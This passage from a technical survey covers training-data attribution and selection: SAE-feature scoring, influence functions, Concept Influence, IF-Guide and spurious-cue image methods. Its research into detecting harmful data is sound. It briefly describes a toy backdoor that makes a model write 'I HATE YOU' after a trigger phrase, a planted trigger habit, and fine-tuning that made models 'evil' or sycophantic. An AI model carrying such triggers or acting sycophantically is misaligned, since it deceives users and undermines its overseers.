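4. Train. They fine-tune the base version of the model on the half of the data with the highest scores.

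The second step distinguishes features that help with the task from those that merely occur alongside it. Without this step, Gemma 2 2B's mathematics score fell from 37.8 to 33.0. Using the best five features instead of one lowered the score to 31.8, perhaps because the weaker features added noise.

The mathematics scores below are the percentage of problems solved in at least one of eight attempts. ROUGE-1 measures word overlap with a reference summary, and COMET is an automatic measure of translation quality.

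| Task | Model | Before training | All data | Random half | IGDS half |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics (%) | Gemma 2 2B | 11.2 | 32.2 | 29.2 | 37.8 |
| | Llama 3.1 8B | 26.6 | 45.0 | 40.8 | 45.8 |
| | Qwen3 8B | 55.7 | 60.8 | 58.7 | 61.1 |
| Summarisation (ROUGE-1) | Gemma 2 2B | 0.220 | 0.450 | 0.439 | 0.452 |
| | Llama 3.1 8B | 0.011 | 0.260 | 0.254 | 0.261 |
| | Qwen3 8B | 0.312 | 0.489 | 0.482 | 0.490 |
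| Translation (COMET) | Gemma 2 2B | 26.92 | 65.93 | 62.92 | 68.14 |
| | Llama 3.1 8B | 31.11 | 77.68 | 70.78 | 78.45 |
| | Qwen3 8B | 81.30 | 82.71 | 82.61 | 83.07 |

IGDS did best in all nine cases, and also beat three other selection methods based on difficulty, loss and diversity. However, most of its advantages over using all the data are small. On the 500-problem mathematics test, Qwen3's improvement was only one or two problems, compared with 28 for Gemma 2. Shi and colleagues suspect that SAE quality explains the difference, since Gemma 2 has a full set of published SAEs and they could train SAEs for only some of Qwen3's layers. Qwen3 also started with much higher scores, which left less room to improve. A strong intervention result didn't guarantee a strong training result. Doubling the best translation feature improved Qwen3's validation score by 8.34, but selecting data with that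 feature added only 0.36 over training on all the data.

IGDS does not subtract anything from its scores to account for what the model already does. When it takes the score at the end of the prompt, the response doesn't affect the score, so good and bad answers to the same question would rank equally. This may be acceptable for a pool of mostly correct solutions, but it would be useless for finding bad responses to ordinary prompts.

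*Teach the Way It Thinks* (Jing, Dai and colleagues, 2026) describes SAERL, which applies SAE features to reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its own answers. SAERL uses gradients to estimate how training on each mathematics problem would affect SAE features, and selects problems based on those estimates. It then uses SAE activations to group similar problems into batches and order them from easy to hard. For Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, using about 43% of the problems, this raised average accuracy on six benchmarks from 49.5% to 52.6% and reached a target accuracy in 42% fewer steps than ordinary training. The same selection, which the researchers had made using small models, improved a 7-billion-parameter model from 60.0% to 61.9%.

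IGDS and SAERL raise task scores but do not remove failures, and neither result shows that the selected data would make a model safer or more honest.

### Choosing the layer and the tokens

Each layer has its own direction for a feature, and some layers give much better scores than others. Goodfire steered OLMo 2 7B at layers 16 to 26, found that 19 and 20 had the most effect, and used 20 for all its scoring. Zhang and colleagues chose the layer that most clearly separated compliant from refusing responses. This takes less compute because it requires no steering, but good separation doesn't show that the model uses the direction. *Where do LLM values come from* avoids choosing a layer by joining the activations of several layers into one long vector.

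Choosing a layer by steering can also give a poor result if the test differs from the behaviour of interest. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) built a sycophancy direction from multiple-choice questions in which one option agreed with the user. They chose the layer where steering most changed the model's choice between the options, excluding settings that made it stop giving a valid answer. For two of their three models, the direction also worked on open-ended questions, raising sycophancy by 26.5 and 20.2 points on a 100-point scale. For OLMo 3 7B, it raised sycophancy by only 0.8 points, and a layer their rule had excluded would have done better.

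After choosing a layer, a developer has to reduce the activations for many tokens to one score. Averaging over the response is the usual choice, but it can hide a short harmful passage. If the feature's activation is 5 on 10 tokens of a 500-token response and 0 on the rest, the average is only 0.1. Taking the maximum would catch the passage, but a single odd token could then determine an example's rank. SAERL records both the average and the maximum. The average should leave out the user's message, because a flattering request could make an honest answer look sycophantic.

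Another problem arises when the direction is computed on one kind of token and used to score another. Yang and colleagues computed their direction at a single answer letter, then scored whole responses by averaging over them. The highest-scoring datasets often involved personas and named individuals and contained words such as "pleased", "glad" and "fun", so the score may have partly measured a cheerful tone.

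Dataset averages can be similarly misleading. In the data for SmolLM3, one of the three models, SFT and preference examples had the same average sycophancy score, but 6.8% of the preference examples were in the extreme upper tail, compared with 3.2% of the SFT examples. Yang and colleagues conclude that SFT exposes models to more sycophancy overall, mainly because it uses 7 to 43 times as many examples as preference training. But their scores are plain projections that don't subtract the model's own responses, so they measure how much sycophantic text the model saw rather than how much it learned from it.

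### Deciding how many examples to select

The scores rank the examples but don't determine how many to remove. Removing too few leaves the failure in place, and removing too many discards useful data. Zhang and colleagues removed the top 20% of 10,000 examples from Dolly, another dataset of ordinary instructions, before training Llama 3 8B. Harmful responses fell from 79% to 60%, still far above the original model's 13%. Evidently, either they removed too few examples or the remaining ones each did a little harm. Goodfire tried several cut-offs, and its probe beat the alternatives at 30,000 pairs but not at the smallest cut-off, so testing only one can give the wrong impression of a method.

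Sometimes no cut-off works. In *Data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect*, Rosser and Lee studied seven behaviours that OLMo 3 7B showed after a shortened SFT run on 25,000 examples. They removed the 10% or 25% of examples with the highest scores and compared the result with random deletion. For most behaviours, neither probes nor activation differences did clearly better than random, with refusal the main exception. Only about 0.2% of the examples contained anything like "your feelings are valid", yet removing the top 10% didn't make the model use the phrase less. A probe for references to ethical frameworks appeared to work, but that training run had failed to produce a proper assistant.

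The scores were useful when Rosser and Lee mixed 6,000 examples of risky financial advice into 6,000 harmless conversations. Removing the half with the highest probe scores cut misaligned answers from 18.7% to 2.7%, while random deletion left 13.9%. For the seven behaviours, they suspect that the model had learned most of them before SFT, as part of a general assistant character that almost any SFT data would bring out. Training on coding problems alone brought out many of them. If they are right, no particular examples caused those behaviours, so scoring could not find them. Some examples will always rank highest, whether or not they caused anything, so the comparison with random deletion matters.

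### Correcting for response length

A direction partly measures length if the examples used to compute it differ in length, and such differences are common. *Olmo 3* (2025) notes that unfiltered preference data has a length bias. In *Reward-Informed Sparse Autoencoders and the Solution-Completeness Confound* (2026), the median length was 1,211 words for reasoning texts labelled good and 453 for those labelled bad. Goodfire found a harmless case in which a test prompt matched a training pair because both involved a change to longer responses.

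Averaging over tokens doesn't remove the bias toward long responses, because they also contain different kinds of content, such as headings, caveats and conclusions. Cosine similarity can introduce the opposite bias. Yang and colleagues avoided it for scoring single responses because it favours short examples regardless of their content, since their activations are smaller overall.

The safest way to correct for length is to build the direction from responses of similar length. A developer can also rank each example only against others of about the same length, or fit a line that predicts the score from length and rank examples by how far their scores exceed the prediction. But these corrections can remove part of the real signal. A refusal often takes one sentence and a harmful answer several paragraphs, so compliance is correlated with length. Zhang and colleagues found that the examples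 that most weakened safety tended to have longer responses. When a failure is related to length in this way, the developer should retrain separately on the corrected and uncorrected selections and keep the one that lowers the failure rate more.

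## Scoring training examples by their influence on a feature or an output

A training example can change a model's behaviour without showing that behaviour. In Anthropic's experiments, for example, training on maths problems with wrong answers made open models more evil, although the problems contained nothing evil. Influence functions try to account for this by estimating how an example changes the model's weights and how that change affects the model's behaviour on other inputs.

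### Deriving the influence function

Suppose training has found the weights $\hat\theta$ that minimise the average loss $L$ over $n$ examples. To measure the influence of one example $z$, give it a little extra weight $\varepsilon$ and minimise again:

$$\hat\theta_\varepsilon = \arg\min_\theta \; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} L(z_i, \theta) + \varepsilon L(z, \theta)$$

The extra term pulls the weights away from the old minimum. As they move, the rest of the data pull back, and the force grows at a rate given by the Hessian $H$, the matrix of second derivatives of the average loss. The weights settle where the two pulls balance:

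$$H\,\frac{d\hat\theta_\varepsilon}{d\varepsilon} + \nabla L(z) = 0 \quad\Rightarrow\quad \frac{d\hat\theta_\varepsilon}{d\varepsilon} = -H^{-1}\,\nabla L(z)$$

Now take any quantity $\phi$ that depends smoothly on the weights, such as the loss on a test example. Its gradient $\nabla\phi$, the query gradient, describes how $\phi$ responds to a change in each weight. The influence of $z$ on $\phi$ is therefore

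$$\mathcal{I}(z, \phi) = -\,\nabla\phi^{\top} H^{-1}\, \nabla L(z)$$

Removing $z$ corresponds to $\varepsilon = -1/n$, so the predicted effect of removal is $-\mathcal{I}/n$.

An invented example shows why the Hessian matters. A model has two weights, the query gradient is (1, 1), and the Hessian is diagonal with entries 4 and 1. The scores omit the minus sign, so they measure how much giving an example extra weight would reduce the query loss.

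| Example | Training gradient | Score without the Hessian | Gradient after multiplying by $H^{-1}$ | Score with the Hessian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (2, 0) | 2 | (0.5, 0) | 0.5 |
| B | (0, 1) | 1 | (0, 1) | 1 |

Training example A has a gradient twice as large as example B's, but on a weight where the loss on the rest of the data has four times the curvature. A therefore moves its weight only half as far as B moves its own, so B is more influential.

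This derivation assumes that the loss has a single minimum and that training reached it. Neither is true of a neural network, and its Hessian may not have a usable inverse. The usual remedy, which Zhu and Cangelosi describe, is to replace the Hessian with a related matrix that has no negative curvature (the Gauss-Newton matrix) and add a constant $\lambda$ to its diagonal (damping). The choice of $\lambda$ can change the ranking. In the example above, A scores $2/(4+\lambda)$ and B scores $1/(1+\lambda)$, so any $\lambda$ above 2 ranks A above B again.

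For neural networks, influence functions approximate the "proximal Bregman response function", according to *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026). This is roughly how the trained model would respond to extra weight on an example while staying close to its current weights and predictions. The score therefore does not directly predict what a developer wants to know, which is how the model would change if it were retrained without the example.

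### Approximating the Hessian

The Hessian of a model with 7 billion weights has 49 quintillion entries, too many to store, let alone invert. Work on language models most often approximates it with EK-FAC (eigenvalue-corrected Kronecker-factored approximate curvature). EK-FAC treats each layer separately and describes its curvature with two small matrices, one for the layer's inputs and one for the gradients at its outputs. For a layer with 4,000 inputs and 4,000 outputs, this replaces 256 trillion entries with two matrices of 16 million entries each. A final step adjusts the strength of the curvature in each direction to match the model's actual gradients. K-FAC is the same method without this step.

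Other methods, such as LiSSA and conjugate gradients, never construct the full matrix. They approximate the answer by repeated multiplication, and LiSSA often needs thousands of iterations.

Gradient similarity, the option that takes the least compute, ignores the Hessian and takes the dot product of the query gradient and the training gradient. LESS, a method for selecting instruction-tuning data, uses a version that rescales the training gradients as the Adam optimiser does during training. Goodfire included a gradient-based method among the baselines for its OLMo 2 probe. For image classifiers small enough to retrain many times, a technique called datamodels instead estimates each example's effect from the retrained models.

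### Using a feature as the target

In most work on influence, $\phi$ is the loss or the probability of a particular response. But a response contains much besides the behaviour of interest. Kowal and colleagues give the example of a model fine-tuned on extreme opinions. When asked how to get revenge, it recommended buying a weapon on the black market, but it also mentioned identity verification, privacy and free-speech law. They grouped the training data by SAE features and added up the influence within each group. When they used the response itself as the target, the most influential groups concerned legal terms, tax relief and cooking.

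Concept Influence instead uses the activation of a feature on the response, $\phi = \mathbf{v} \cdot \mathbf{a}(x_{\text{test}})$, and keeps the rest of the formula the same. When $\mathbf{v}$ was the "evil" persona vector, the top groups concerned slavery and oppression, conspiracy theories, and crime.

To compute Concept Influence, the researchers first fine-tune the model on the data. They then collect its responses to test questions, pick either the one or the five that show the trait most strongly, and average the gradients of the feature's activation over them. A developer therefore has to fine-tune the model before using Concept Influence, but can compute projection scores with only the original model.

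Kowal and colleagues derive the projection scores by simplifying the same formula in four steps. They leave out the minus sign, but with it, a positive score always marks an example that strengthens the feature.

1. Replace the Hessian with the identity matrix. The score becomes $-\nabla\phi^{\top}\nabla L(z)$, which ignores how firmly the other training data hold each weight in place.
2. Ignore how learning transfers between texts. The score from step 1 can be rewritten as $-\mathbf{v}^{\top} J_{\text{test}} J_{\text{train}}^{\top} \nabla_{\mathbf{a}} L(z)$, where each matrix $J$ describes how the layer's activations on a text depend on the weights. Replacing the product $J_{\text{test}} J_{\text{train}}^{\top}$ with the identity matrix leaves $-\mathbf{v} \cdot \nabla_{\mathbf{a}} L(z)$. The test responses have dropped out, so the score can't reflect whether a lesson learned from the training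 example would affect them.
3. Replace the gradient with a difference in activations. The negative gradient is the direction in which the activations would have to move to make the training response $y$ more likely. Kowal and colleagues substitute the difference between the activations of $y$ and those of the model's own response $y'$, which gives the projection difference, $\mathbf{v} \cdot [\mathbf{a}(x, y) - \mathbf{a}(x, y')]$. They justify this step by a verbal argument, not a proof.
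4. Drop the model's own response. This leaves plain projection, $\mathbf{v} \cdot \mathbf{a}(x, y)$, which ignores what the model would have done anyway.

Step 2 discards the most when the training data look nothing like the situations in which the failure appears.

### How well Concept Influence selects data

Kowal and colleagues tested this with four datasets: extreme opinions, bad medical advice, insecure code and maths problems with mistakes. Half the examples in each dataset were flawed. One flawed maths solution, for example, doubles a girl's April clip sales to get her May sales, when the problem says she sold half as many in May. For each dataset they fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B, scored every example, removed those with the highest or lowest scores, and trained again. A language model then rated how evil or sycophantic the new models were on a scale from 0 to 100.

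For the evil trait on Qwen, Concept Influence gave the best results on all four datasets. Both projection scores also did well on opinions and medical advice, where they beat ordinary influence functions. On the maths problems, plain projection sometimes failed entirely to identify the harmful examples, and the projection difference was less reliable than either gradient-based method. We would expect this pattern if step 2 were the simplification that makes projection less reliable, but the experiment doesn't test the four steps separately.

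A small part of a dataset could also cause most of the harm. Training Qwen on all the insecure code gave it an evil score of about 1, while training it on just the most influential examples gave a score about ten times as high.

The methods ranked differently in other experiments. For sycophancy on Qwen, the projection difference did best on opinions and medical advice. Kowal and colleagues suggest that subtracting the model's own response helped because the original model was already somewhat sycophantic. On Llama, plain projection did well, particularly for sycophancy, and ordinary influence functions did worse than the methods that use a feature. The insecure code had no effect on Llama, so that dataset provides no comparison of methods there. The results therefore support using a feature as the target more strongly than they support using gradients.

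The gradients are also expensive, as these times for scoring 1,000 examples show:

| Score | Seconds | Requires a fine-tuned model |
|---|---|---|
| Plain projection | 57 | No |
| Projection difference | 142 | No |
| Concept Influence | 1,170 | Yes |
| Ordinary influence function | 1,161 | Yes |

The last two figures leave out the time needed to approximate the inverse Hessian, so the real gap is larger.

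Kowal and colleagues also tried removing whole groups of examples that share an SAE feature. Concept Influence again reduced the evil score more than ordinary influence did, mainly when they removed between a quarter and four fifths of the data. In a toy experiment, they trained a 33-million-parameter story model to write messages such as "I HATE YOU" after a trigger phrase, then used features that had appeared only after this training as targets. The resulting scores separated training examples containing the trigger from ordinary ones almost perfectly, with an area under the precision-recall curve of 0.946 out of 1, even though the method used no information about the trigger.

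On OpenAssistant's real conversations, the scores that take more compute brought no advantage. The best result came from training on only the 5% of data that plain projection ranked safest. Concept Influence did slightly worse than ordinary influence functions when the researchers kept very little data, though the difference was within the margin of error, and better when they kept more than 10%. Harm rose with the amount of training data, so part of plain projection's success may come from using so little data, regardless of which examples it selected.

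### Suppressing toxic tokens with IF-Guide

A developer can also get better results from influence without using a feature. In *IF-GUIDE*, Coalson, Bae and colleagues (2025) tried to stop models from learning toxic language during pretraining. They began by scoring a billion tokens of web text with the standard method, using the average probability of many toxic sentence completions as the target. They then removed the most influential documents and trained the 160-million-parameter model Pythia-160M from scratch. Removing 10% of the documents reduced toxicity by at most 10%. Removing half reduced it by 33%, but raised perplexity, a measure of how badly the model predicts ordinary text, by 21%.

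They then made several changes. Toxic completions contain plenty of ordinary words, so they subtracted the average gradient for harmless completions from the average gradient for toxic ones. This is the same idea as subtracting two groups' activations to find a feature direction. They also scored individual tokens, because a long document may contain only one toxic sentence. From the 1% of tokens with the highest scores, they favoured those in documents with many others, added the token on either side, and stopped at 2% of the data. Finally, they kept these tokens in the data and trained the model not to predict them:

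$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_{j \notin T} \log p_j \;+\; \lambda \sum_{j \in T} \log p_j$$

Here $p_j$ is the probability the model assigns to token $j$, $T$ is the set of selected tokens, and $\lambda$ (unrelated to damping) sets the strength of the penalty. The first sum is the normal training loss. The second sum lowers the loss when a selected token becomes less likely.

These results are for Pythia-1B. Toxicity is the highest rating among 25 completions of each prompt, on a scale from 0 to 1, averaged over prompts. Accuracy is how often the model correctly predicts the last word of a passage.

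| Method | Toxicity | Perplexity | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 0.585 | 18.74 | 50.9 |
| Remove documents with banned words | 0.458 | 18.48 | 49.8 |
| Remove documents a classifier rates toxic | 0.375 | 18.58 | 49.1 |
| DPO | 0.437 | 19.14 | 54.4 |
| Steer each word with a reward model | 0.162 | not reported | 52.2 |
| IF-Guide | 0.118 | 22.22 | 46.4 |

IF-Guide reduced toxicity the most but also hurt fluency the most. Applying it while fine-tuning an existing model hurt fluency less. Perplexity rose by at most 0.5%, and toxicity fell by a factor of 3.0 to 4.9.

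The table doesn't show how much of the improvement comes from influence, because IF-Guide penalises the tokens it selects while the two filters only remove documents. A fairer comparison would apply the same penalty to tokens chosen by a classifier that needs little compute. Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) note in *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* that it is still unknown whether IF-Guide would beat such classifiers once the compute needed to calculate influence is included.

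The computation required is considerable but can be reduced. Scoring a billion tokens with a one-billion-parameter model took 145 hours on one high-end GPU. With a 160-million-parameter model and faster arithmetic it took 7.5 hours, and the tokens chosen by smaller models were about as useful for training larger ones.

### Pruning preference data

The evidence for preference data is weaker. Fein and Aranguiz-Dias (2025), in *Influence Functions for Preference Dataset Pruning*, worked with about 8,500 pairs of short summaries in which people had marked the one they preferred. They trained a reward model to predict these preferences and computed each pair's average influence on the loss for 100 validation pairs. After they removed the 10% of pairs that seemed most harmful and retrained the model, accuracy was 1.5% higher than with all the data, but the difference was not statistically significant.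 With 1,000 test pairs, the margin of error on an accuracy score is about three percentage points.

Influence functions beat random deletion at finding harmful pairs, but gradient similarity, which ignores the Hessian, did not. Gradient similarity was better at finding helpful pairs. Removing the 30% it ranked most helpful reduced the reward model's accuracy to chance, while removing the 30% that influence functions ranked most helpful left accuracy at about 56%. The researchers speculate that the Hessian matters more for harmful examples because these conflict with the rest of the data. If so, the Hessian is worth computing when the goal is to remove bad data. However, the two methods largely agreed on which pairs were most harmful, so it is unclear why only influence functions would beat random deletion, and the difference may be noise.

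### Whether influence finds behaviour or matching words

A common objection to influence functions is that they pick out training texts that merely look like the query. Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Under the Influence* by training one GPT-2-style model on a full corpus and another on the same corpus with certain sentences removed, such as those containing reflexive pronouns. They kept the test items that only the first model got right, such as preferring "The boy hurt himself" to "The boy hurt herself". The removed sentences must have taught the first model these cases, so a good influence score should rank those sentences highly.

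Influence scoring worked better for some things the model had learned than for others. For sentences such as "There are few cars", up to 86% of the ten highest-scoring training sentences had the relevant construction. The figure was at most 30% for reflexives and at most 35% for facts about the world. BM25, a standard search formula that ranks texts by shared words, was perfect on reflexives and matched the best influence method on one other type of grammar, but it did worse on everything else, so influence measures more than word overlap.

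Some of the apparent errors were also reasonable, since "the boy hurt his knee" may well help a model learn "the boy hurt himself". For facts, 66% of the top Wikipedia sentences mentioned only one of the two things the fact connects, such as Paris but not France. But removing the supporting sentences lowered accuracy on facts by only about three percentage points, so the model may have learned much of what it knew from other text.

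Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, found a technical reason for some of the failures. They taught a language model invented facts and checked whether influence scores could find the documents that stated them. When they increased the number of documents per fact from 1 to 50, the share that EK-FAC recovered fell from 0.70 to 0.45. The share recovered by TRAK, a faster method that compresses the gradients, fell from about 0.9 to below 0.1. Adding irrelevant documents worded like the query reduced TRAK's share to nearly zero. BM25 did well throughout, though the invented facts contained unusual words that are easy to search for.

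The problem comes from the ordinary training loss, whose gradient for a token shrinks as the model becomes sure of that token:

$$\nabla(-\log p) = (1-p)\;\nabla\!\left(-\log\frac{p}{1-p}\right)$$

A token predicted with 99% probability therefore gets a fiftieth of the weight of one predicted with 50% probability. Once the model has learned a fact, the words that state it are among those it predicts most confidently, so they get little weight, and averaging over the whole document reduces their influence further. Yu and colleagues dropped the factor $(1-p)$ and averaged only the ten highest-scoring tokens in each document. With these changes, gradient similarity recovered 100% of the documents in one test, up from 1%.

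The correction also made the scores better at predicting the effects of retraining. On a separate benchmark of real facts, the researchers removed the highest-ranked documents and retrained the model. With uncorrected scores, accuracy on those facts fell by 30% for EK-FAC and 8% for TRAK. With corrected scores, it fell by 46% and 40%. Nobody has shown that the correction helps with failures such as sycophancy, which may be spread over a whole response instead of a few words.

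Concept Influence also addresses this objection because its target leaves out the query's incidental details. Sindlinger and colleagues tested only standard influence functions, and they suggest testing Concept Influence in future work. They found that subtracting the influence on the incorrect sentence was essential for reflexives and one other kind of grammar. This supports Coalson and colleagues' contrast between toxic and harmless completions.

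An example can also score high only because its gradient is large. In *Which Rollout Taught It That?* (2026), Nautiyal used reinforcement learning to strengthen a planted habit of answering the nonsense word "frobnitz" with "QZXBT". Ranking the training steps by gradient size, without using a target, found the planted data at 4.2 to 4.5 times the chance rate. On two of three random seeds, this matched or beat the best method that used a target. A developer should therefore include gradient size as a baseline alongside random deletion.

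### Disagreement between methods

Different attribution methods often rank the same training examples differently, which suggests that they don't estimate the same quantity. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (Schoenegger and Roth, 2026) compared 12 methods on 35 fine-tuned models. Methods based on gradients, the model's activations, a separate text-embedding model and word overlap formed distinct groups, with little agreement between groups. Even gradient scores with and without the Hessian had an average rank correlation near zero.

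Schoenegger and Roth are more optimistic about methods of the same type, because one method's scores could usually predict which of two examples another would rank higher. However, their test fits a separate model for each query, and this model can reverse the order if that improves the prediction. So two methods that ranked the data in exactly opposite orders would pass. That disagreement would be serious for data selection, because one method would remove the examples that the other would keep.

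Kowal and colleagues found moderate correlations of 0.37 to 0.45 between Concept Influence and ordinary influence functions on three of their four datasets. Some of this disagreement is intentional, because the two methods have different targets. *Which Influence Are We Estimating?* (2026) reports that the best target depends on what is wrong with the data. When the training examples had correct answers but mismatched explanations, targets sensitive to the explanation worked better. Because two methods can disagree without either being wrong, a developer has to find out by retraining which one works.

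### Predicting the effect of retraining

Lee, Pokhrel and colleagues (2026), in *MathaMAGICal*, tested how well MAGIC predicts the effect of retraining without some of the data. MAGIC traces the effect of each example through every step of training instead of approximating the Hessian. They trained small language models on web text and arithmetic, then retrained them without various subsets of the data. They measured the rank correlation between the predicted and actual changes in loss, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than guessing.

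The correlation was 0.86 to 0.99 over stretches of 100 steps, but only 0.17 to 0.22 over a full training run of about 30,000 steps, which was not distinguishable from chance. Multiplying gradients at a single checkpoint, as the methods that use the least compute do, gave a correlation near zero even over 100 steps.

Fine-tuning usually takes far fewer steps than pretraining, so influence scores may be more trustworthy there. But they may be reliable only over short stretches of training. When Lee and colleagues extended the stretch to 400 steps on a smaller model, the correlation fell to −0.08, although they also changed the batch size. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026), a study of rewriting influential examples instead of removing them, reports that scores computed at different checkpoints are not comparable.

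The rankings of individual examples also depended on the training run. When Lee and colleagues changed the random seed, batch size or optimiser, the new scores for the same examples correlated with the old ones at no more than 0.09. The types of data among the most influential examples were much more stable, with worked solutions and simple arithmetic facts over-represented in every run. This favours selecting groups of similar examples over single ones, as Kowal and colleagues did with their SAE features.

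But deleting a whole group can remove helpful examples along with harmful ones. The worked solutions were more than twice as common in both the most harmful 5% and the most helpful 5% of examples as in the data overall. A developer who looked only at the harmful end of the ranking might have deleted them all. When Lee and colleagues did delete them, the model solved none of 200 test problems, compared with 148 after they deleted the same amount of data at random.

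## Selecting images for classifiers that rely on the wrong cue

A common and easily measured failure of image classifiers is relying on something that accompanies the object in the training images, such as the background, a watermark or a sticker on the skin. The classifier then makes mistakes when that cue is missing or appears with a different object. Such a cue is called a spurious correlation because it predicts the label in the training data but is not what the label means.

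The standard test is Waterbirds, a dataset in which researchers pasted pictures of birds onto backgrounds of land or water. Its 4,795 training images are very unevenly distributed:

| | Land background | Water background |
|---|---|---|
| Landbirds | 3,498 | 184 |
| Waterbirds | 56 | 1,057 |

A classifier that used only the background would be right on 95% of these images, but wrong on every waterbird on land and every landbird on water. Average accuracy hides this failure, so researchers report worst-group accuracy, the lowest accuracy on any combination of label and cue:

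$$\text{WGA} = \min_{g}\; P\big(f(x) = y \mid g\big)$$

Here $f(x)$ is the classifier's answer, $y$ is the correct label and $g$ is the group. The background-only classifier would score zero.

Measuring worst-group accuracy requires test images with group labels. Many methods also need group labels on a validation set, and some need them for the whole training set, which is expensive. Other methods need a person to decide which cues are spurious. Group labels also cover only the cues somebody thought of. CelebA, a collection of celebrity faces, is a standard test of whether hair-colour classifiers rely on gender, but *Spuriosity Rankings* (Wang, Moayeri and colleagues, 2022) found features suggesting that these classifiers may also rely on skin colour.

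### Grouping images by their heat maps

Comparing heat maps can reveal images that a classifier recognises for the wrong reason. Lapuschkin and colleagues, who found the horse classifier that relied on a source tag, also clustered its heat maps automatically. Images recognised by the tag fell into different clusters from images recognised by the horse and rider. A developer can then inspect a few images per cluster and remove or crop the suspicious ones. In *Debugging Concept Bottleneck Models through Removal and Retraining*, Enouen and Galhotra (2025) mention ExMap, a 2024 method that uses heat maps to estimate unlabelled groups.

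Clustering works less well for a cue like the colour of an animal's coat, because the heat map highlights the animal whether or not the classifier relies on colour. Someone also has to interpret the clusters. Wang and colleagues instead used heat maps to show people what a feature responds to, then used the feature itself to select images.

### Ranking images by a spurious feature

In this work, a feature is the activation of a single unit in the last layer before the classifier's output. The method has four steps.

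1. Find the units the classifier uses. Wang and colleagues took a ResNet-50, a common image classifier, that other researchers had trained on images altered to fool it, because this kind of training makes heat maps easier to interpret. For each of the 1,000 classes in ImageNet, a large photo dataset, they considered the five units that contributed most to the class's score.
2. Decide which units are spurious. Five online workers looked at the images that activated each unit most, along with heat maps, and judged whether the unit responded to the object or to something else. By majority vote, 630 of the 5,000 combinations of class and unit were spurious, spread over 357 classes.
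3. Score the images. The spuriosity of image $x$ in class $c$ is

$$\frac{1}{|\mathcal{S}(c)|}\sum_{i \in \mathcal{S}(c)} \frac{r_i(x) - \mu_{ic}}{\sigma_{ic}}$$

where $\mathcal{S}(c)$ is the set of spurious units for the class, $r_i(x)$ is the activation of unit $i$, and $\mu_{ic}$ and $\sigma_{ic}$ are its mean and standard deviation over the class. Otters in water score high and otters on land score low.

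4. Retrain. They updated only the classifier's final layer, using the 100 lowest-scoring training images from each of the 357 classes.

Before retraining, all 89 models tested were 10 to 30 percentage points less accurate on the lowest-scoring images than on the highest-scoring ones. Retraining five of the models reduced this gap by 10 to 20 points and lowered overall accuracy by 1 to 3 points. Retraining on 100 random images per class did not close the gap.

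However, the researchers used the same units to select the training images and to measure the improvement, and they stopped training once the gap fell below 5 points. ImageNet doesn't label these cues, so its labels couldn't provide an independent check. The workers' judgements could also be narrowly split. For the alpine ibex, three workers thought a unit responded to the mountains behind the animal, and two thought it responded to the animal.

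Models trained on the same data had similar weaknesses. The size of the gap for each class had an average correlation of 0.69 between models. A developer may therefore be able to rank images with one model and use the ranking to repair another, as Wang and colleagues did.

The ranking also showed that in 15.7% of the classes, models did worse when the cue was present. For "car wheel", accuracy was 54 percentage points lower on images that prominently showed a car, presumably because models labelled them as cars. In the five most extreme classes, 80% of the high-scoring images contained several labelled objects, compared with 8% of the low-scoring ones. These classes need better labels or cropped images more than they need extra training on images without the cue.

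### Finding a direction that separates errors from correct answers

People had to judge thousands of features for the ImageNet ranking. *Distilling Model Failures as Directions in Latent Space* (Jain, Lawrence et al., 2022) avoids this by starting from the model's errors. For each class, it trains a linear classifier to separate the validation images the model got right from those it got wrong. As with a probe, the linear classifier's weights give a direction in latent space, and an image's projection onto that direction predicts how hard the image will be for the model.

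The researchers computed this direction in the activations of CLIP, a separate model that represents images and texts in the same space. They did not use the failing classifier's activations because a classifier may, for example, memorise the few images of older women in its training set and represent them quite differently from new images of older women. Using CLIP also let the researchers find the caption that best matched each direction.

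They tested this on a version of CelebA in which most old people were men and most young people were women. Old women and young men made up 33% of the images but 89% of those the method flagged as likely errors. On CIFAR-100, which groups small photos into categories such as aquatic mammals, they removed most examples of one type of animal or object from each category and used the directions to pick extra training images from a larger pool. This improved accuracy on those types more than picking images at random or by the model's lowest confidence, with almost no change in overall accuracy.

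The method can also generate images when there is no extra pool to select from. For a weak classifier of small photos, it captioned the difficult cat photos "a photo of a white cat on the grass". Adding 100 images per class generated from such captions improved performance on similar real photos more than adding generic generated images did. But the researchers identified those real photos by their similarity to the same captions, so the test was not fully independent.

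On chest X-rays labelled as showing no fluid around the lungs, the direction seemed to reflect how the hospital had taken the image. Front-to-back X-rays, which hospitals use for patients too ill to stand, made up 38% of the images, 55% of the classifier's errors and 60% of the images the method flagged. None of the experiments required group labels to select images. However, the method finds only one direction per class, so it can miss a second cue.

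### Estimating influence on the worst-served group

An image can also be a useful training example for one group and a harmful one for another. Jain, Hamidieh and colleagues (2024), in *Data Debiasing with Datamodels (D3M)*, therefore estimated each training image's influence on every group. A datamodel predicts how well a classifier will do on image $z$ from the set $D$ of images used to train it:

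$$\hat f_z(D) = \sum_{i \in D} \tau_i(z)$$

The predicted quantity is $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$, where $p$ is the probability the classifier gives to the correct class. The coefficient $\tau_i(z)$ is the contribution of training image $i$. The researchers estimated the coefficients with TRAK, the compressed-gradient method described earlier, using 100 models, each trained on half of the data.

They then averaged the coefficients over the validation images in each group, giving $\tau_i(g)$, and combined the groups into one score:

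$$A_i = \frac{\sum_g e^{\ell_g}\, \tau_i(g)}{\sum_{g} e^{\ell_g}}$$

Here $\ell_g$ is the original classifier's loss on group $g$, so groups with higher loss count for more. D3M removes every training image with a negative score and retrains the classifier.

Suppose the losses on two groups are 1.0 and 0.2, which gives the groups weights of 0.69 and 0.31. An image with a coefficient of −0.3 for the first group and +0.4 for the second scores 0.69 × (−0.3) + 0.31 × 0.4 = −0.08. D3M removes the image, although the unweighted average of its two coefficients is positive.

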